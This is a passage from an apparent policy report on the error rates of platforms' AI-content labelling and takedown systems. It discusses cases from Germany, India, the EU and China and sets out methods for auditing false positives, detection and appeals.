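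YouTube's automated copyright system, Content ID, is closer to an AI classifier. YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) lists about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of them and won 60% of those disputes, so roughly 2.2 million claims, or 0.3% of the total, were wrong. This is a minimum, because it includes only claims that uploaders disputed. Many claims divert a video's advertising income without blocking it, so some uploaders with a good case won't have thought it worth disputing the claim.

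### What Germany's NetzDG shows

Critics expected Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, to turn out badly. From January 2018, it required large social networks to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Fines could reach 50 million euros.

If platforms had removed whatever anyone complained about, removal rates would have been near 100%. Tworek and Leerssen's *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (2019) collects the companies' own reports for the first half of 2018:

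| Platform | Items reported under the law | Items removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |

The platforms rejected most complaints, despite the deadlines and the size of the fines. The German government's own evaluation in 2020 found no sign of widespread over-removal. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared German and Austrian Twitter users before and after the law, and found that German tweets on sensitive subjects became less hateful. This partly supports the view that liability makes platforms try harder.

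The removal rates are weaker evidence than they look. A low rate may only mean that users complained about a lot of legal material, and it doesn't show whether the removed posts were illegal. Platforms also check complaints against their own rules first, and the count could leave out removals under those rules. Facebook's tiny total reflects users' trouble finding its complaint form, and the authorities later fined the company 2 million euros for incomplete reporting.

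By contrast, *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a later study by the research centre The Future of Free Speech, tracked comments on large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the platform and country, and Germany's shares were the highest. But the study can't show that NetzDG caused these deletions, because they include spam and comments that page owners may have removed, and platforms are free to ban legal comments.

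NetzDG's design probably explains much of its mild record. Platforms were fined for failing to run a proper complaints system, so wrongly leaving up a single post cost them little, and c_miss was small. For an Indian platform that believes each missed deepfake threatens its immunity, c_miss is much larger, so the German figures give little reason to expect a similarly mild result there.

### Millions of restrictions in India

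Vengattil and Kalra (2026) report in *What is Modi's automated takedown law* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, the first half-year under the country's amended rules. That was about 130 times the 41,357 it restricted in the previous six months.

Rule 4(4) caused the jump. It now requires large platforms to find and block content "exactly identical" to material already ordered removed, and is not directly connected to declarations or AI classifiers. Meta attributes the jump to automated matching, not to more legal requests. This is plausible, since *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that agencies sent only about 298,000 links to all platforms between March and July.

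The figure shows that a platform will build, within months, a system that acts on millions of items when its safe harbour depends on it, but not how many of those actions were wrong. Software should detect exact copies far more easily than AI content, yet the Indian Youth Congress alleges in its petition to the Delhi High Court that the system catches much more than copies. Its examples include birthday greetings, a wedding invitation and a tribute, all restricted between 29 September and 23 November, and it says their only common feature is Rahul Gandhi's name or photograph. According to the petition, none of the notices cited a court order or government direction. Sinha adds the case of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya, whose account Instagram restricted from September to October.

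These are selected complaints, and Meta disputes the petition. Biswas (2026), in *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*, reports that Meta's lawyer argued the challenge to the law is between the central government and the petitioner. The court has adjourned the case until 18 January. Even if every example proves to be an error, a few dozen in 5.44 million would be a tiny fraction. A 1% error rate would mean 54,400 wrongly blocked items, and nobody has published the data that would show which rate is closer to the truth.

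The rule calls for human oversight and periodic review of the tools for accuracy and bias. If Meta has done such reviews, their results would be the most useful evidence in the case.

AI content was a large part of the earlier total. Meta's page *India*, which covers content Meta restricts under local law, lists more than 22,000 items that it blocked under court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians. They are apparently from the second half of 2025. Copies of such items are presumably among the 5.44 million now.

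### The European Union's moderation database

The EU's database of moderation decisions can't fill the gap. It records 130 million removals of synthetic media and 1.4 million labels, but the synthetic-media tag doesn't show why a platform acted, as Sekwenz warns, and the totals have other problems.

The database counts statements, not separate items, and its totals depend on how each platform reports. Facebook filed about 118 million of the 153 million statements and Instagram about 31 million, so 98% of them reflect the reporting practices of one company, Meta.

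The count of 1.4 million labels from all platforms in two and a half years is almost certainly too low. Meta alone counted 690 million labelled items in 29 days of October 2024. Even if only a small fraction of those were visible in Europe, the true count would be higher than 1.4 million. Many of Meta's labels came from creators' own declarations, which are not restrictions and need no statement of reasons.

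Nothing here links the removals to liability for missed AI content either, because EU law imposes no such liability on hosts. Legal scholars cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues doubt that even a breach of the AI Act's disclosure duty would require a platform to remove a post. A useful test would compare the stated grounds for removing synthetic and non-synthetic posts before and after a country made platforms liable.

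Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels that bears more directly on labels with little downside for the platform. Of the videos examined manually, 37.3% were benign but carried a warning, and only 7.7% were harmful or misleading without one. A health warning is not an AI label, and the study doesn't isolate TikTok's motives. But the cost rule predicts this tilt toward over-labeling when a label has almost no downside for the platform and a miss brings bad publicity.

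### Comparing the remedies

**Reasonable process.** The law could punish a platform for failing to run adequate checks, but not for individual misses. An honest miss would then go unpunished, which removes the pressure to flag at 1%. NetzDG's fines worked roughly this way, as do India's rules on the lenient reading. But somebody has to define "adequate". EU law requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, but as Rijsbosch and colleagues observe, neither the Digital Services Act nor its guidance specifies how platforms should handle the risk of mislabelling. A platform could meet a vague standard by buying a well-known classifier, even if it never checked whether the classifier still worked.

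Regulators could bring the cut-off back to 33% by penalizing wrong flags. If a miss costs the platform 10, a wrong flag would have to cost it 5. Regulators would learn only of the errors that creators prove. If creators prove half of them, the penalty for each proven error would have to be about 9.8, on top of the 0.1 the platform already loses on each wrong flag. The platform would then have a strong motive to reject appeals, so an outside body would have to decide them. With the looser cut-off in the small example, the platform would also pay 400 for errors that cost society 80, and a small platform might stop accepting video. Reducing the penalty for misses is a cheaper way to reach the same ratio.

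**Audited error rates.** A regulator could set a maximum false-positive rate and let the platform catch as much as it can within that limit. With a limit of 5% in the small example, even a platform under heavy liability would have to stop at the looser cut-off, because the very loose one flags half of all human-made work. The limit works without anyone having to estimate the harm from a miss, but it depends on a trustworthy sample of human-made uploads. An average can also hide an artist whose style the classifier always misclassifies, so the limit would need to hold for separate genres and languages as well.

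**Notice and appeal.** Appeals undo some of the harm a wrong flag does to a creator, and hearing them costs the platform money. Suppose a ten-minute review costs the platform about 1.7 units, at the earlier rate of 0.5 for three minutes, and half of wrongly flagged creators ask for one. A wrong flag then costs the platform about 0.9 instead of 0.1, and its cut-off under heavy liability rises from 1% to about 9%. That is a substantial improvement, but still far below 33%. Tang's case suggests that courts can add pressure by making platforms explain their flags, though few people will sue over a label.

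| Remedy | Effect on a platform facing 10 per miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable process | Removes the penalty for honest misses | Needs a definition of adequate checks |
| Penalty of 5 per wrong flag | Raises the cut-off to 33% | Expensive, and depends on creators proving errors |
| Ceiling on false positives | Caps wrong flags whatever a miss costs | Needs reliable samples of human-made work |
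| Notice and appeal | Raises the cut-off to about 9% | Many creators never appeal |

The process duty and the ceiling on false flags work best together. The ceiling defines adequate checking, which the process duty leaves undefined, and the process duty removes a platform's reason to flag as much content as the ceiling allows. The rules would also need a minimum detection rate on a test set, or a platform could comply by flagging nobody. India could do this through guidance on what verification requires, without rewriting the rule. Appeals would still be necessary to correct the errors that the ceiling permits.

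Holding a platform liable for a specific item makes most sense once someone has reported it. A person whose face appears in a fake video knows it is fake, so their complaint is better evidence than a classifier score, and a platform that ignores it can't claim it didn't know. Some complaints will be false, as has happened with copyright. A politician could report a genuine recording as a deepfake. The platform would need time to ask the uploader for the original file, and India's two-hour limit for impersonation complaints is too short for that.

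## Auditing whether the regime works

A limit on false positives works only if someone outside the platform can check that the platform keeps to it. Outsiders can now roughly estimate how much AI content appears without a label, but they know far less about how often platforms flag human-made work as AI-generated, and almost nothing about what happens on appeal.

### What an auditor has to estimate

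| Rate | How to calculate it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration rate | Declared AI uploads ÷ all AI uploads | Creators' labels on Instagram and TikTok, but not on X or YouTube |
| Detection rate | Flagged AI uploads ÷ undeclared AI uploads | Platforms' own labels on Instagram and TikTok, but not removals or lost reach |
| False-positive rate | Flagged human-made uploads ÷ undeclared human-made uploads | Labels, but seldom whether a person made the work |
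| Reversal rate | Flags overturned ÷ flags appealed | Only what the platform publishes |

The platform holds the records behind all four rates, but it doesn't know whether each upload is AI-generated either, so it can count its flags exactly without knowing how many are correct.

The reversal rate is easy to misread. In the earlier example, a platform that decided every appeal correctly could report that 38% of appeals succeed or that it reverses 5.6% of its flags. Neither figure matches the true share of wrong flags, which is 11%, because half of the wrongly flagged creators never appeal.

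The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many decisions they reversed after complaints, along with indicators of the error rate of their automated tools. It doesn't require separate figures for AI labels.

### The audit of August 2026

Rijsbosch and colleagues opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and searched for 15 words linked to public risks, such as "war", "storm" and "migrants", and five linked to AI. They had to scrape the posts because the data that platforms give researchers doesn't include AI labels. Removing duplicates and older posts left 10,722. They then drew 500 at random to check by hand, with 100 from the risk words and 25 from the AI words on each platform.

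The researchers judged 75 of the 500 posts to be deepfakes under their reading of EU law. Searches for the risk words had found 43 of these, of which 14 (33%) carried an AI label.

The paper's abstract attributes these labels to the platforms, but the count also includes labels that creators added through the platforms' tools. The 33% therefore measures coverage, the share of AI content that carries a label from any source, not the detection rate. On Instagram and TikTok, creators added about 40% of all AI labels in the full dataset. If the same share applies here, creators added about six of these 14 labels, and the platforms caught only eight of the 37 undeclared deepfakes, or 22%.

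Sampling error is large too. If the 43 were a random sample of deepfakes on such subjects, the true coverage could be from about 20% to 48%. Each platform contributed only about 11 of them on average, so one more label would raise a platform's rate by about nine percentage points. A platform that had labelled three of 11 could have a true rate from 10% to 57%. The audit found rates between 20% and 50% on the four platforms for AI content from the risk words, but it would be a mistake to rank the platforms by those rates.

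Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that their figures are not platform-wide rates and that they did not try to judge legal compliance. The searches may have influenced what the platforms recommended, and on Instagram and YouTube the researchers collected only short videos. Their results also predate Meta's December rule.

The sample could not include posts that the platforms had already removed, so the audit provides little evidence about enforcement by removal. When the researchers checked again two to four weeks later, four deepfakes were gone, three from TikTok and one from Instagram. Two of them had carried labels.

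Coverage also overstates what viewers notice. In the full dataset, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. Viewers had to open the post's description to find the rest.

### How far the annotators agreed

All of these figures depend on people judging by eye which posts AI had made. All three coders checked the first 50 posts, and their agreement on the main labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.51 and 0.91. Alpha is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two coders. Two coders then checked each of the remaining 450 posts, and their kappas were the 0.59 to 0.69 reported earlier.

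The pairs agreed 83% of the time on whether a post was fully synthetic, partly synthetic, free of signs of AI or impossible to judge, and disagreed on about 77 of the 450 posts. They settled each disagreement by discussion, which gave every post a single label but doesn't show that the label is right.

Because the coders counted only posts with clear signs of AI, they probably missed the most convincing fakes. If they missed ten unlabeled deepfakes, coverage would fall from 14 of 43 (33%) to 14 of 53 (26%).

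The coders could use captions and account names as supporting evidence, which may push coverage the other way. A creator who mentions AI in the caption makes the post easier to recognise as AI-generated and is probably also more likely to label it. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by showing coders only the pictures and videos, without labels or hashtags. Its coders disagreed on about 10% of posts in a first sample and about 4% afterwards, though its simpler categories made agreement easier.

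### Coverage in 2025

Stanusch and colleagues at AI Forensics examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #pope, in Spain, Germany and Poland. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* then tracked, for a month, 354 TikTok accounts that post AI content in bulk. Later that year, professional fact-checkers searched six platforms for AI-made misinformation as part of Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026).

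| Audit | Period | AI content examined | Labelled or disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues | 16 June 2025 | TikTok search results | 42% |
| Stanusch and colleagues | 26 June 2025 | TikTok search results | 59% |
| Stanusch and colleagues | 18 June 2025 | Instagram search results | 3 of 13 posts (23%) |
| AI Forensics | 2025 | 354 TikTok accounts posting AI content in bulk | 45% |
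| Science Feedback | October 2025 | Misinformation with AI images or video, six platforms | 16.5% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | August 2026 | Deepfakes from risk words, four platforms | 14 of 43 posts (33%) |

The table does not establish a trend because the audits measured different things. The 2025 TikTok figures include disclosures made in a hashtag or caption, while the 2026 figure includes only the platforms' standard labels. Science Feedback looked only at misinformation, whose creators have more reason than most to hide AI use.

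Even the same method gave 42% on TikTok and then 59% ten days later. The platform's labelling is unlikely to have improved that much in that time. The search results had probably changed, and a technical fault stopped the second search from collecting anything for #trump in Spain.

Rijsbosch and colleagues think labelling has improved since 2025, partly because platforms now apply a larger share of the labels themselves. They have strong evidence that the platforms' share has grown. In June 2025, creators had applied all but one of the official labels in the TikTok search results, but by August 2026 they had applied only 37% of TikTok's labels. It is harder to say whether overall coverage has risen.

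### The blind spot

These audits look for AI content and check whether it is labeled. To measure false positives, an auditor would have to start with human-made content and check how much of it is labeled, but nobody has a reliable sample of recent posts known to have been made without AI. A video may be AI-generated even if a coder finds no signs of AI in it.

Five posts in the August 2026 audit illustrate the difficulty. They carried AI labels, but the coders had classified them as unclear or as showing no signs of AI. The coders spent a lot of time on each and still couldn't find clear evidence. In each case, the platform may have wrongly flagged a genuine video or correctly flagged a fake good enough to fool three experienced coders. The creator may also have declared the AI use.

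The coders had put 323 of the 500 posts in those two categories. If all five labels were platform errors, the false-positive rate would be about 1.5%, and with sampling error it could be as high as 3.6%. If all five were correct, the audit found no false positives. Within that range, the platform's flags could be nearly all right, or mostly wrong once users declare 95% of their AI content.

Auditors can partly get around this by checking old posts. Few people could have made a realistic AI video before 2022, so nearly every AI label on a video from before then would be an error, just as nearly every flag on an old admissions essay was. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on posts from earlier years, but their sample starts in August 2023, when good image generators were already available. The method would work only on platforms that recheck old uploads, and it would not test a classifier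 on pictures from current phones.

Meta's December rule will make wrong flags harder to find. An audit that collects posts through recommendations, as the August one did, will miss most of the posts that the rule excludes from recommendations, including genuine ones that Instagram flagged by mistake. Coverage in such a sample would also rise, because the sample would no longer include the undeclared fakes that Instagram had caught.

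### What official counts can show

Platforms and regulators prefer to publish totals. According to Stanusch and colleagues, TikTok said in its risk report under the Digital Services Act that it had labelled over 4 million AI-generated videos within a year, but they found only one label applied by TikTok in their search results. Both findings can be true, because the share of AI videos that TikTok labels can't be calculated without knowing how many are on the platform.

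The total number of flags can also grow because a platform is making more mistakes. In the example of ten million uploads a day, the platform flags 720,000. If looser checks raised its false-positive rate from 1% to 5% without catching any more AI content, it would flag 1,040,000, and a regulator counting flags would mistake the 44% increase for an improvement.

China publishes the most totals. Besides the 220 million items that platforms had labelled by early 2026, Yu Yonghe's article, as translated by Geopolitechs, reports that AI services such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labelled more than 150 billion items when generating them. The ratio of these totals, about 0.15%, doesn't measure the share of AI content that platforms label, because most of what people generate with a chatbot never gets posted. Yu also cites a survey in which 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels. That is good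 evidence that labels are visible, but not that they are correct, and the article gives no error or appeal figures.

Counts of enforcement actions are even harder to interpret, because they combine different offences. The February 2026 total of 13,421 accounts and 543,000 items came from a campaign against unlabelled AI content, but TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) lists invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fabricated incidents among the violations. Many of those posts would have broken the rules even with a label. The following month, six platforms removed more than 37,000 videos, and MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) shows that these also included fabricated drama and staged marketing.

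Such totals are easy to misreport. In early May, the Cyberspace Administration announced penalties against more than 98,000 accounts. *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) lists missing AI labels as one of several violations, alongside publishing news without naming a source. *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (OECD, 2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes the whole total to unlabelled AI content. A reader who relied on that entry would greatly overestimate how many accounts China had penalized for failing to declare AI content.

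Comparing removal totals over time doesn't help much either. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports that the first phase of China's annual campaign against AI misuse removed over 960,000 items in 2025. The first phase in 2026 removed more than 6 million, according to *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) from the Hong Kong news agency HKCNA. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) puts the second phase at more than 5.61 million. The sixfold rise between the two first phases could reflect more misuse, more effort, wider definitions or more mistakes. The campaign also covers vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, so missing labels may account for little of the rise.

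The removal totals show that regulators are active and that platforms respond to them. Yicai Global (2026) reports that in March the regulator told 12 major platforms to test and improve their content-labelling tools. If the platforms ran those tests and included human-made videos, the unpublished results would be more useful than any of the removal totals.

### Sampling what the platform did not flag

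A better audit would begin with random samples of both flagged and unflagged undeclared uploads. In the example of ten million uploads a day, 8.8 million are undeclared, and the platform flags 720,000 of them. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of the flagged uploads and 1,000 of the unflagged ones, and classifies every one correctly.

The flagged sample would contain about 889 correct flags, which puts precision between about 87% and 91%. The unflagged sample would contain about 20 AI items. Scaling this up to the 8.08 million unflagged uploads gives between 105,000 and 248,000 misses a day, so the detection rate lies between 72% and 86%. An auditor who checked only flags could not calculate the detection rate.

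The flagged sample also gives a false-positive rate of about 1%, to within 0.2 points, from only 1,000 checks, provided the reviewers make no mistakes. If they took one in ten correctly flagged AI items for human-made work, the estimated number of wrong flags would rise from 80,000 to 144,000 a day, and the estimated false-positive rate would rise to 1.8%.

Science Feedback's audit accounted for uncertainty better than most. In each country, one fact-checker annotated 500 posts per platform and a second independently checked 100 of them. The published intervals reflect both sample size and disagreement between the two fact-checkers.

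The sample was also weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter it as one with 10,000. That is the right choice for measuring what viewers see, but such a sample would almost never include a photographer's picture that lost its audience because of a wrong flag. To measure harm to creators, an auditor needs a second sample in which every upload has the same chance of selection.

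Getting either sample requires the platform's help. Science Feedback asked six platforms for random samples under the Digital Services Act, and only LinkedIn supplied one. For the others, it built its sample from keyword searches, which can't include posts the platforms had removed. The Act also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and those auditors have a right to the data that researchers struggle to get.

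### Test uploads with known answers

Using files of known origin avoids depending on unreliable reviewers. The upload tests by Indicator and by Rijsbosch and colleagues used only AI-generated files. An auditor could also commission genuine photographs, recordings and videos, and keep the camera's raw files as proof. Some of this work should have ordinary edits, such as a removed speck of dust or a replaced background, because these have caused many of the complaints. The AI-generated files should include some with their marks intact, some without marks and some that the auditor has disguised.

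The number of files depends on the rate the auditor wants to measure and the precision required. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *e*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Estimating a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 human-made files (3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002²). Measuring a detection rate takes far fewer files, because a margin of a few points is good enough.

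| What the auditor wants to establish | Files needed |
|---|---|
| A detection rate of 80%, to within 4 points | About 385 AI-generated |
| A false-positive rate of 1%, to within 0.2 points | About 9,500 human-made |
| A false-positive rate of 0.1%, to within 0.02 points | About 96,000 human-made |
| That the false-positive rate is below about 0.1% | 3,000 human-made, with no errors |

The last row uses an approximation. If the true error rate is *w*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* files is (1 − *w*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *w* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no errors in 3,000 files can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. But a classifier with a true rate of 0.01% would still make at least one error in that test about a quarter of the time, so a regulator would need to allow a retest with a larger set.

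These sample sizes assume that errors are independent, which they may not be. Suppose, as before, that the classifier misreads the style of one creator in fifty, wrongly flagging 30% of that person's work and 0.4% of everyone else's. If 9,500 people supply one photograph each, the margin stays at 0.2 points. If 95 photographers supply 100 each, it grows to almost 0.9 points, and there is about one chance in seven that the classifier misreads the style of none of them. In that case, the audit would report a rate of about 0.4% and miss the problem. An audit is therefore more reliable with many contributors than with many files from each.

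The auditor needs the same numbers of files for each genre, language or type of camera that gets a separate figure. Ten genres at 3,000 files each would need 30,000 files, which is too many to post from ordinary accounts. A regulator with the necessary powers could have the platform run the files through its live system without publishing them. The regulator could also post a small share publicly to check that the platform treats real uploads the same way.

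Auditors can't measure the declaration rate with test files, because they decide for themselves how to answer the upload form. Measuring it still requires a sample of real uploads and reviewers who can recognise AI content, so it will remain the least certain of the four rates.

To audit appeals, the auditor should take a random sample of flags from the platform's own records, including flags that nobody appealed, and trace whether the creator knew about each flag, how long any review took and how much of the audience had gone by then. The auditor should also check whether the platform flagged the same account again. The Pinterest user who won every appeal but got a new label on each post would raise the platform's reversal rate, making appeals appear to work.
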